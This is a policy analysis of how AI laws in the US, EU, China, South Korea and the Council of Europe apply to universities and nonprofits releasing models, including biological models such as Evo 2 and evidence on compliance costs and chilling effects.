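Noncommercial developers may be able to train such a model sooner than the threshold suggests. If the compute needed for a given capability fell fourfold each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 6 × 10^24 in two years, slightly less than Apertus used. A public university project could then train a model as capable as one that the laws now treat as a frontier model while staying far below every US threshold.

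Lowering the compute threshold to the EU's figure of 10^25 would cover more of the companies' models and still leave out Apertus and Olmo 3. But legislators would have to keep lowering it, and each cut would cover more models that were no longer unusual. Legislators could also set separate thresholds for especially dangerous fields. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a lower one for biological models. Regulators could also use compute only to decide which models need a test, and base the heavier duties on the result. Anyone able to train a model of this size could afford a short test.

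The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the government raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials would have to set them to cover the developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms. Such improvements, however, are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

California's Department of Technology can recommend raising or lowering SB 53's thresholds. The law requires it to consider input from academics and the open-source community, and to make its first assessment by 1 January 2027.

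## Rules in China and South Korea that attach to services and businesses

China's main rules on generative AI apply only to those who offer a service to the public, so a university that publishes a model without running a service has no duties under them. South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to "AI business operators", a term broad enough to include some nonprofits and individuals. Unlike US state laws, neither country's rules use a revenue threshold to decide who must manage a model's risks.

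### China's public-service test

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures in July 2023. Article 2, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. The article excludes companies, universities, research institutions and similar bodies that research, develop or use the technology without providing such a service.

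The drafters added this exclusion late. According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an earlier draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, directly or indirectly. The final text dropped the reference to development and covers only services provided directly to the public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the final text as excluding both research and internal use.

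This exclusion is much easier to apply than the EU's research exemption because a project's purpose doesn't matter. A Chinese university can develop a model with a company and remain outside the measures as long as neither offers it to the public. But a company could also train the country's most capable model and have no duties under the measures if it used the model only internally, although other laws, such as those on personal data, would still apply.

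China's measures treat anyone who offers a service to the public as a "provider", including individuals and those who only give access through a programming interface. The measures make no exception for free or small services. Providers must prevent discrimination and prohibited content, such as calls to overturn the socialist system. When they find illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Some of these duties are closer to censorship than to safety, and none specifically requires testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

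The measures do not define "the public", so a university's chatbot for enrolled students might count as internal use. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the university would be the chatbot's provider. Article 2 of the measures could also mean that a university with one public service loses the exclusion for all its other models. It makes more sense to judge each activity separately, because the measures apply to using AI to provide a service, not to institutions as such.

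A university that starts a public service may also have to account for how it trained its model before the launch. Article 7 of the measures requires providers to train on lawfully obtained data and, where necessary, to have people's consent to use their personal information. A team that kept no records while the measures didn't apply to it could find it hard to prove that it did so.

#### Later rules and a proposed AI law

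China has since added rules but kept the public-service test. Its measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, apply to online service providers that earlier rules already covered. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, lists the measures among several Chinese regulations for particular applications. Park considers China unlikely to adopt the comprehensive AI law that a group of scholars drafted in 2024.

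### South Korea's AI business operators

South Korea's Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Kang, in *South Korea's AI Framework Act and Its Obligations for Businesses* (2025), translates its main definitions. An AI business operator is a corporation, organisation, individual or national institution that engages in business related to the AI industry and does at least one of two things:

- **AI developer:** develops and provides AI.
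- **AI deployer:** provides AI products or services using AI that a developer provides.

The term "deployer" is misleading for anyone who knows the EU's Act. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for the Korean Act, takes it to mean those who supply AI products or services to others. According to Park, the ministry classifies a company that uses AI only in its own operations as a "user", whom the Korean Act protects.

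#### Universities, foundations and individuals

The Act clearly covers some organisations that do not seek profit, because its definition names national institutions. The Korean word for "business" in the definition, *saeop*, can also mean a project or undertaking. Korea's value-added tax law likewise treats a supplier as a business operator whether or not it seeks profit. A foundation that runs a public AI service is therefore very likely an operator, and so is an individual who regularly does the same.

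Publishing research is less clearly a business. A university that uploads a model "develops and provides" AI in the ordinary sense of those words, but South Korea's AI Basic Act applies only if the university also engages in business related to the AI industry. That condition would exclude almost nobody if sharing a model were enough to meet it. The Act probably covers a university that maintains a family of models for companies to use, but probably not one that releases a single model alongside a paper.

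The Act has no research exemption. Kang describes only one exclusion, for AI used solely for national defence or security. The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists two articles on AI research institutes, but they are in the chapter on developing the technology and the industry, not the one on trust and safety.

#### The compute-based safety duty

Article 32 requires operators to manage the risks of their most powerful systems. The decree that implements it sets three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

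1. Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. Its risks could have a broad and significant effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The operator must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. The ministry assigns these duties to developers. No Korean model had reached the compute threshold when Park wrote.

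The threshold is about the same as in the US state laws, but here a charity with a donated supercomputer would, if it is an operator, have the full duty to manage risk even with no revenue. This fits the danger better than a revenue test does. The compute threshold still misses dangerous models trained with fewer operations, because the other two conditions can only remove systems from the category.

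Enforcement is weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than 0.01% of what training such a model might cost. According to Kang's list of finable breaches, an operator that ignores Article 32 can be fined only if it then disobeys an order from the ministry. The ministry has also promised to investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses, for at least a year. An order to suspend a service could matter more than the fine, but it would have little effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

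### Three developers under Chinese, Korean and EU rules

The table applies the rules to three hypothetical developers whose models are below every compute threshold for extra safety duties.

| | China | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university publishes a general-purpose model's weights and runs no service | Outside the measures | Probably outside if the release is isolated | Provider of the model only if the release is a commercial activity |
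| A nonprofit runs a free public chatbot | Provider, with all the duties of a public service | Very likely an operator; must disclose the AI and label its output | Provider of the system; must disclose the AI and mark synthetic content |
| Volunteers abroad publish a model that a local company uses | The company is responsible if it serves the public | The volunteers may be responsible; the company is only if it supplies AI to others | The company is responsible for its system; the volunteers for the model only if their release is a commercial activity |

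The rules are most alike in how they treat the nonprofit's chatbot, since all three make the nonprofit responsible even though it charges nothing. The work required differs a great deal. In Korea, a notice on the screen would meet most of the requirements, while in China the nonprofit would have to control what the chatbot says about politics and might need a security assessment before launch.

The volunteers' model shows a serious flaw in the Korean approach. Suppose a Korean company downloads the model and uses it to reject job applicants automatically, which the ministry counts as a "high-impact" use. The ministry would treat the company as a user, with none of an operator's duties. Those duties could fall only on the volunteers, who may not know that the company exists. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the Act also applies abroad when a system affects Korean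 users or markets.

It is also possible that nobody would be responsible. Park points out that the ministry does not say in its guidelines whether general-purpose models are outside the high-impact rules. The ministry does expect developers to give information and training to the businesses that supply their AI to others, but Park thinks this is hard to do for open-weight models on a platform such as Hugging Face. Under the EU's Act, the company would have duties because it chose to use the model for hiring and can check the results.

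Park, who served on the presidential council that criticised these provisions, argues that the natural meaning of the Korean definition includes companies that use AI in their own work. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could agree with Park. The council has called for amendments to the Act.

If the volunteers instead ran their own chatbot for Koreans, they might have to appoint a representative in the country. A foreign operator needs one if it meets any of these conditions: total annual turnover of at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million), AI turnover of at least 10 billion won (about $6.7 million), an average of at least a million Korean users in the last quarter of the previous year, or an earlier fine under the Act. A popular nonprofit service could meet the user condition even if it earned nothing.

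China's rules are simpler. A Chinese company that builds a public service on the volunteers' model becomes the provider, and must ensure that the model comes from a lawful source and explain its training data to inspectors on request. The company could do this with a fully documented model such as Olmo, but could hardly do so if the volunteers had released only the weights. If the volunteers served the Chinese public directly from abroad and broke the rules, the authorities could block the service but could not withdraw the weights from other countries.

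### Service triggers and release triggers

Noncommercial developers benefit when legal duties attach to services. Researchers can usually tell whether they are running a public service, but they may need a lawyer to decide whether an upload is a "commercial activity" or whether research is its "sole purpose". This approach also puts monitoring duties on the people who run the service, who can carry them out.

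The main disadvantage is that the duties begin too late for precautions that only the model's developer can easily take, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Each company that builds a service on the model would have to add its own filter instead, and those filters would not affect someone who runs the weights on a private computer.

DeepSeek must comply with China's rules for its public chatbot, but publishing the weights of its R1 model does not by itself appear to trigger them, even though DeepSeek is a company. Its checks on the chatbot may also make the published model somewhat safer, but people who download the model do not get any filters that run on DeepSeek's servers.

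Rules that apply when a developer offers a service can also discourage developers from hosting a model on a website, which is safer than publishing its weights, as the EU's treatment of web demonstrations can. A Chinese university takes on a provider's duties if it lets the public try its model on a website, but not if it only publishes the weights.

The EU's rules apply when a model is placed on the market, which should in principle cover a release before any service exists. But for universities, this differs less from China's approach than it might seem. If an academic upload is not a commercial activity, the university has no duties under either law. If it is, the EU's open-source exemption may remove much of the required documentation, and only systemic-risk models must be tested for severe risks. The two approaches differ most when a company openly releases a systemic-risk model, because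 the EU requires the company to assess the risks before release.

A law could use both triggers, because they suit different duties. It could require anyone who publishes a highly capable model, commercially or not, to test it before release, and require anyone who runs a service to monitor that service. Universities with small models would then have no more duties than they have in China, and someone would still be responsible for a dangerous model before its first download.

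### The Council of Europe's research exclusion

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, takes a different approach in its Framework Convention on AI. The treaty requires states to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), it excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with those values.

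The treaty's condition on testing addresses a gap in the EU's pre-market exemption. A test that could expose people's private data on outside systems, a risk the 2026 incidents showed, would arguably not qualify for the treaty's exclusion, even if the model was unreleased.

The treaty's exclusion also ends more completely than the EU's. According to the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, once a system becomes available for use, its design and development should in principle comply with the treaty too. A laboratory therefore has good reason to keep records from the start. The treaty has no commercial condition, so a free release could end the exclusion, although the treaty refers to systems and may not cover weights alone.

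The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to Wahl in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one, made in May 2026 by the EU, which is not a member.

The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private actors through the AI Act, so private universities and charities in the EU should see little change. The treaty covers public universities directly, because its explanatory report counts every public-law body as a public authority. If a public university released a complete AI system free of charge, the AI Act might not apply because the release was noncommercial. The treaty could still require the EU, or member states that had joined it, to protect people's rights from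 the system's effects.

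## Biological models built by universities and nonprofits

Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, published a powerful DNA model called Evo 2 in February 2025. No EU or US law required it to test the model for dangerous abilities first, and probably none would today. Arc took precautions anyway, and its own tests suggest that Evo 2 is of little help in designing viruses that infect people. Other developers may be less careful, and most biological models come from universities and research institutes that the laws on advanced AI hardly cover.

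### What biological models are and who builds them

A biological model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. A DNA model learns to predict the next letter in a genome, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. It can then propose new sequences or estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease. Protein models do similar work with amino acids, the units that make up proteins.

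Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Academics can compete in this field because the main datasets are public and most models are small, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters. A laboratory can also adapt an existing model, and 253 of the survey's 1,196 models were made this way. Companies were more prominent among the 72 best-known models, and they may have others they have never described publicly.

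### How Arc built and released Evo 2

Arc built Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA and researchers from Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) describes several months of training on more than 2,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, each of which counts as a token. The usual estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter per token, gives 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about a third of what Apertus used.

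Arc published Evo 2's weights, code and training data, and opened a website where people can design sequences. NVIDIA's *arc / evo2-40b* lists the Apache 2.0 licence alongside one of NVIDIA's own. By March 2026, people had downloaded Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. Researchers have used the model to study the genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease and the genetics of farm animals. Arc's scientists also used it to design viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

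For safety reasons, the developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from the training data. They found that the model was then worse at making predictions about human viruses, and that its results were "effectively random" when testers asked it to produce proteins from dangerous viruses.

This precaution weakens the model's performance on human viruses, which also makes it less useful for developing vaccines against them. The precaution is less secure now that the weights are public, because, as Epoch AI points out, someone can fine-tune a published model on the kind of data its developers left out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, describes a way to alter a genomic model's weights so that fine-tuning restores less of what the developers restricted.

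### Why Evo 2 falls outside the categories

Evo 2 used about 22 times the compute at which the European Commission usually starts to treat a model as general-purpose. But the Commission also expects a general-purpose model to generate language, images or video, and Evo 2 generates DNA.

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, suggests that the Commission could count DNA and protein sequences as language, since its guidelines do not say that the language must be human. This reading is strained, because the guidelines single out language as something models can use to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and give speech as an example, as Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically to model physical systems.

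Hopkins's other suggestion is more promising. The Commission accepts that, in exceptional cases, a model may be general-purpose without meeting the language test if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Recital 98 of the AI Act, a model should also count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels). Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. A regulator could also cite Arc's publicity, in which one of its founders credits the model with "a generalist understanding of the tree of life" and its chief technology officer compares it to the core of an operating system. But all of Evo 2's tasks belong to biology, and the Act does not settle whether a wide range of tasks within one science is wide enough.

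Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, also escapes meaningful regulation. They report that its smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. Training the smallest version on the 771 billion tokens they mention would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. It is also the only version whose weights the public can download, which makes it the easiest to misuse, and it fails both the Commission's compute test and its language test.

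Even if Evo 2 were general-purpose, the EU would not presume that it poses systemic risk, because its training used less than a quarter of the 10^25 operations that trigger the presumption. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, so legislators evidently had biology in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it would have to establish that a model is general-purpose before it could act on the danger. This is the wrong order for biology, where a model's narrow specialisation may be what makes it dangerous.

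| Rule | Test | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | More than 10^23 operations, and generates language | Enough compute, but probably outside because it generates DNA |
| EU systemic-risk model | General-purpose, with more than 10^25 operations or a designation | Outside unless the Commission finds it general-purpose and designates it |
| EU research exemption | Scientific research as the sole purpose | Probably unavailable, because the licence allows any use |
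| EU open-source exemption for models | Free licence, public weights, no monetisation | Probably available if needed |
| US state laws | More than 10^26 operations | Outside, at about 2% of the threshold |

If the Commission decided that Evo 2 was general-purpose, it would also have to find that somebody had released it in the course of a commercial activity. Arc is a nonprofit, but it publishes models regularly. NVIDIA offers Evo 2 on its own servers as "ready for commercial use" but says it did not develop the model, although Arc credits NVIDIA's scientists as co-developers. Arc is the more likely provider because it coordinated the project. Arc would then owe only the duties that the open-source exemption leaves in place, none of which involves testing. The required summary of training data would be easy to write because the data are already public. The deadline would be August 2027, as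 for BLOOM.

### The US threshold for biological sequences

The United States briefly had a rule that came closer to covering Evo 2. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were provisional until the Commerce Department set its own criteria.

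Evo 2 was well above the biological threshold, but the order might not have covered Arc. The order required "companies" to report models, whereas a separate duty to report large computing clusters also applied to individuals and "other organizations or entities". A nonprofit like Arc could have argued that it therefore didn't have to report its models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before Arc released Evo 2, so the question had no practical effect.

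The threshold was also a crude measure of danger. Epoch AI found that compute does not appear to be the main limit on what biological models can do, and that progress depends more on the amount and quality of data. A threshold of 10^23 would have covered the largest version of ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale offers only through an interface with safety filters, but not a much smaller model that a laboratory trained on data about dangerous pathogens and published without any checks.

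No later federal measure has replaced that threshold. An executive order of May 2025 tightened the conditions on federal grants for risky biological research, but it covered laboratory work on pathogens, not model training. Another, in June 2026, set up a voluntary channel for developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but it concerns cybersecurity. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, consider 30 days a poor guide to how long a biological assessment needs, because it may take months.

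Congress has paid more attention to biological data than to the models trained on it. CINA Radio's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. The ideas behind the last two come from a congressional commission on biotechnology, which wanted to make good data easier for researchers to find and use. Better data would help universities build better models, which makes it more urgent to decide who checks those models. Starks's *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (2026) reports that later that month lawmakers introduced a bill to strengthen the cybersecurity of biotechnology firms and genomic data. Better security would protect data and models that their owners keep private, but not a model like Evo 2 that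 anyone can download.

### How many biological models have safeguards

Epoch AI's 2026 survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its researchers searched three databases of scientific papers, which gave about 34,000 results, and used language models to select the relevant papers and extract details. They found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models, or about 38. More than half of the models with safeguards were general language models from leading companies. Among the other models, only 1.4%, or about 17, had a safeguard. Only 2.5% of all models had a risk assessment before release.

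*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), an earlier survey from the same organisation, similarly found safeguards in fewer than 3% of the more than 360 models it covered, although the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

These percentages may be slightly too low. In the 2026 survey, people checked every safeguard that the software found but reviewed only 72 models in full, so they could have overlooked safeguards that the software missed. A safeguard that a paper does not mention would not count either. The percentages are also a poor measure of how many dangerous models lack protection, since some models, such as a tool that predicts how well a drug dissolves, may not need any.

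The think tanks RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience tried to answer that harder question with their Global Risk Index, which rates tools by how easily someone could misuse them. They placed about 23% of the leading tools in the highest category, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* continues this work. The index is a better basis for law than the raw percentages because it suggests that most tools could safely stay unregulated and a minority need attention.

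### How much risk these models add

Experts disagree about whether biological models make a serious attack more likely. Peppin et al. (2025) reviewed the published research and concluded that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk from either language models or biological tools. They found many of the studies speculative, or unclear about their methods.

Qureshi and colleagues are more worried. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, though they call this judgement subjective and did no experiments. They also argue that a tool can matter even if it doesn't enable an attack by itself, because small advantages at several steps add up.

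The disagreement depends partly on how likely attackers are to fail at the steps the models don't make easier. In a hypothetical attack with seven steps, an attacker with a 50% chance of success at each would have about a 0.8% chance of completing them all. If the models raised the chance to 70% at four of the steps, the overall chance would rise nearly fourfold, to 3%. But if one of the other three steps had only a 1% chance of success, the overall chance would be about 0.06% even with the models' help. Someone who thinks laboratory work will stop nearly every attacker can therefore accept that the models help and still consider the added risk small.

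Hopkins also distinguishes chatbots, which might enable more people to attempt an attack, from biological models, which might eventually make the worst attacks more destructive. If so, studies of whether AI helps novices would be of little use in assessing the risk from models that universities build, because the most dangerous users of those models would be experts.

The separation between general-purpose models and specialised biological models is also weakening. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) about general-purpose agents that can plan work and operate specialised tools. An agent might let someone with little training use a tool that once required an expert. Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about the models of early 2025 is therefore less reassuring. The company that built the agent may have to assess this risk under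 EU law, and it could test the agent together with popular open tools. Those measures would not address the risk from people who use the tools without the agent.

The evidence is too weak to justify heavy duties for every laboratory that trains a protein model. It better supports checking the few models trained on data about dangerous pathogens. If the worried experts turn out to be right, it will be too late to act on models whose weights are already public.

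### Duties based on data or capability

Legislators could base duties on a model's training data. Anyone who trained a model on data from listed dangerous pathogens would have to assess it before release, regardless of the model's size or the developer's employer. Most biologists would be unaffected. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, offers some precedent because it requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms. Developers used it for 38 of the models in Epoch AI's survey. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that RAND's proposals for preventing AI-enabled attacks also include protecting biological datasets.

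Evo 2's test results suggest that the choice of training data affects what a model can do. But organisms share ancestors, so a model may learn about one organism from its relatives. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* lists as an open question whether models learn so much this way that restricting a few viral datasets would achieve little and still inconvenience the scientists who study those viruses.

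A duty based on what the finished model can do would avoid that problem. Benjamin Trump and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Jassi Pannu and others to test biological models, before deployment, for the abilities that could cause the most serious harm. But these tests need specialists whom a small laboratory may not have, and publishing detailed results could be dangerous. A law could combine the two approaches by using the training data to decide which models need a test, and the test results to decide whether a developer may publish the weights.

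### Funders, biosafety committees and journals

Universities already answer to several bodies that could impose some safety requirements without a new AI law. A funder, for example, can ask applicants what data they will use and how they will decide on release, make payment depend on the answers, and add money for testing. These questions come before training, when it is still easy to leave data out. Funders' rules apply regardless of whether a release is commercial or how much revenue the developer has.

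A funder can set conditions only on the projects it pays for. Arc relies largely on private donors, so conditions on federal grants might not have covered Evo 2, although some of Arc's partners at public universities receive such grants. Computing suppliers could also set conditions. At the rate Ai2 paid for Olmo 3, training Evo 2 would have cost about $5.6 million, so a requirement to spend $100,000 on safety tests would have added less than 2% to that cost.

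University biosafety committees review laboratory experiments with genetic material. They know the local researchers and can stop a project, but they are used to judging physical work. Benjamin Trump and colleagues explain that such oversight depended on things institutions could see, such as a protocol or a shipment, whereas a worrying ability may now lie in a model's weights. A 2024 US policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational research that could help someone design dangerous pathogens. The May 2025 order directed officials to revise or replace that policy.

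A committee could have researchers state on a short form whether their model used data from dangerous pathogens, and send only the doubtful cases to outside experts. If every model needed a full review, researchers would wait months for approval of harmless work. Collaborations such as Evo 2, which five institutions built, are harder to handle because each committee might assume that another is responsible.

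Journals are in a worse position to influence a model's release because they usually see the model afterward. Arc released Evo 2 in February 2025, and *Nature* published *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) more than a year later. By then a reviewer could have asked for better documentation, but it was too late to change the decision to release the weights.

### Managed access and open science

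Developers can also let approved people use a model without publishing its weights. *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, from the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), summarises a framework in which developers rate a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. For dangerous models, this is much safer than open release because the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

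Benjamin Trump and colleagues favour a temporary restriction. A developer that found a worrying ability would delay release while selected experts tested the model and strengthened defences, such as the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. They want the developer to state in advance what must happen before the restriction ends, because it could otherwise use safety as an excuse to keep competitors out.

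Restricting access to models hinders science. Some researchers turned Evo 2 into a compact tool for studying how DNA folds, which cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. That would have been much harder if they could only send queries to Arc's servers. Scientists in poorer countries or at little-known institutions may also struggle to prove they are legitimate, even though they may be the first to face an outbreak. And a university would have to pay for servers and staff for as long as people used the model, whereas publishing the weights costs almost nothing.

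EU law could add to these costs if the Commission brought biological models into the general-purpose category without changing anything else. A university that restricted access to its model would then lose the open-source exemption.

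## Evidence on whether the rules deter noncommercial releases

Several universities, foundations and public bodies have published language models since the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and some have documented their training data better than the largest companies have. Critics predicted that the rules would discourage such releases, but the main critics discussed here do not name a model that a university or charity withheld because of the Act, though such cases may exist.

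A law has a chilling effect when people drop lawful, worthwhile work because they are unsure what the law requires or cannot afford to comply. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous model is not an example, since safety duties exist partly to stop developers from releasing such models.

Chilling effects are hard to measure because an unreleased model leaves no public record, and lawyers' advice is usually confidential. Developers also hold models back for other reasons, such as poor results. Researchers could survey developers about their reasons, but those who dislike the law might be more likely to reply.

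Researchers can instead count releases before and after a law takes effect. Economists led by Rebecca Janssen did this for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and found in 2022 that launches of new apps on Google's store had fallen by about half. The same method would work poorly for university language models, because so few are large enough to count as general-purpose that one new supercomputer could change the total more than a law would.

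### The 2023 warning about the AI Act

In July 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, GitHub, Creative Commons and Open Future issued a joint policy paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. GitHub warned in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that the Act "risks chilling open source AI development".

The six organisations objected mainly to duties that the European Parliament's draft set for "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. The table compares four of those duties with the final rules for an open-source model not classed as posing systemic risk.

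| Duty in the draft | Objection | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Run a quality management system | Volunteers lack the money and specialist staff | No such duty for models |
| Involve independent experts | Hiring auditors is costly and often unnecessary | No such duty |
| Measure the resources used in training | Only the owner of the computers can do this accurately | Open-source developers are exempt |
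| Keep documentation for ten years | An informal group may have nobody to take responsibility | Open-source developers are exempt |

The prediction was about a draft that never became law, so later events cannot show whether it was right. Legislators removed all four burdens for most open-source developers, so the warning may have helped prevent the harm it described.

The organisations had less success with two other requests. They wanted the Act to state that sharing open-source components in a public repository does not place them on the market, but the final text does not clearly say so. They also wanted the research exemption to allow limited testing in real-world conditions, including public demonstrations, but Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from the pre-market exemption. Much of the uncertainty that academics now face comes from these two points.

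Many of the models that the organisations wanted to protect also fall below the compute threshold that the Commission later set. The organisations praised EleutherAI's Pythia models as tools for studying how language models behave. EleutherAI trained the largest, which has 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. This took about 2.2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold above which the Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose.

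Two years later, a guide on Hugging Face's community blog, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), was much more positive. It describes the Act as designed to "facilitate or automate compliance" for researchers and open-source developers, and tells readers that the Act adds no duties when a project "primarily" aims to release a model as a scientific artifact. This is too reassuring, because the research exemption requires research to be the "sole purpose", and Wernick and Meding doubt that it covers publication at all. A researcher who relied on the guide might publish a model that a reader of Wernick and Meding would withhold, so any chilling effect depends partly on the advice people receive.

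### The academic objections to SB 1047

Critics of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, made similar predictions about academia. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that August that the bill would cripple academic and public-sector AI research. She expected developers of large models to release fewer open models if they could be liable for other people's misuse, which would leave academics with less to study and build on.

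This harm would have been mostly indirect, because hardly any university could have reached the bill's cost thresholds of $100 million for training a new model and $10 million for fine-tuning one. Li also objected to the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, but by then legislators had limited it to copies the developer controlled. Her concern about liability was stronger, because a company that might be held liable for a copy someone else altered has a reason not to publish the weights.

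Because of the veto, nobody can check whether companies would have reacted this way. Google and NVIDIA have continued to publish open-weight models since SB 53, California's later law, took effect in January 2026. But this is weak evidence against Li's prediction, because SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement and the duty to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### How the Apertus developers complied

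Apertus is a useful test because its Swiss developers released it in September 2025, a month after the EU duties began, and published a lot about how they prepared. The telecoms company Swisscom (2025) says they took account of the AI Act's transparency duties as well as Swiss data protection and copyright law.

#### Filtering the data

Most of the work went into the training data. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers to stay away. The Apertus team selected the million English-language sites and the million other sites that supplied the most text, then collected their robots.txt files from January 2025 where still available. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages from every earlier collection back to 2013. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

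The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders in most of the text. In nine languages, it removed the 5% of documents that its software rated most toxic.

The Apertus developers fine-tuned their models only on datasets whose licences allowed redistribution and commercial use. To measure the effect, they fine-tuned the smaller model with and without the restricted data. They report that the licence filter lowered the average score by 5.8%, but the 13 scores they print fall by nearly 7% on average. Two versions of one general-knowledge test account for the entire net loss. The other 11 scores hardly change on average, so the filter seems to have greatly reduced one kind of performance and barely affected most others.

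The Act accounts for only part of these losses. It requires developers of models like Apertus to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, but it does not require them to remove toxic text or reject every dataset with a noncommercial licence. A university that did only what the law requires would probably lose less performance. Still, the Apertus case suggests that compliance can weaken a model without stopping its release, an effect that a count of releases would not show.

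#### The documents for version 1.5

EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announces a second version, also trained on images and audio. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) follows the EU template. It reports 17 trillion tokens of text, lists the main datasets with their licences, and links to a copyright policy and a usage policy.

The summary names the institute as the provider and gives 14 July 2026 as the date it placed the model on the EU market. In practice, the developers therefore accepted a status that lawyers still dispute for academic releases. They left the field for an EU representative blank, which the open-source exemption probably allows.

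The summary confirms that the developers used web crawlers and synthetic data but describes neither. They reused their January 2025 list of opt-outs, although the new training data runs to April 2026. If a website started blocking AI crawlers in mid-2025, its older pages could still be in the training data.

#### Staff and cost

The technical report for the first version names about 100 people. Two of them, both advisers, work at the Swiss law firm Vischer and also wrote a general assessment of how Swiss law applies to the data used to train language models. There does not seem to be a published figure for the staff time or money spent on compliance.

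A rough comparison suggests that the cost of compliance was bearable. At the rate Ai2 paid for Olmo 3, the computing for the first Apertus model would have cost about $17 million. Employing one person for a full year to handle compliance, at $170,000, would have added 1% to that. The same expense would add more than half to the cost of a 7-billion-parameter university model that took $325,000 of computing. Fixed costs therefore matter most for models just large enough to be covered. But a team that already publishes its data should need far less than a year to fill in the six-page template.

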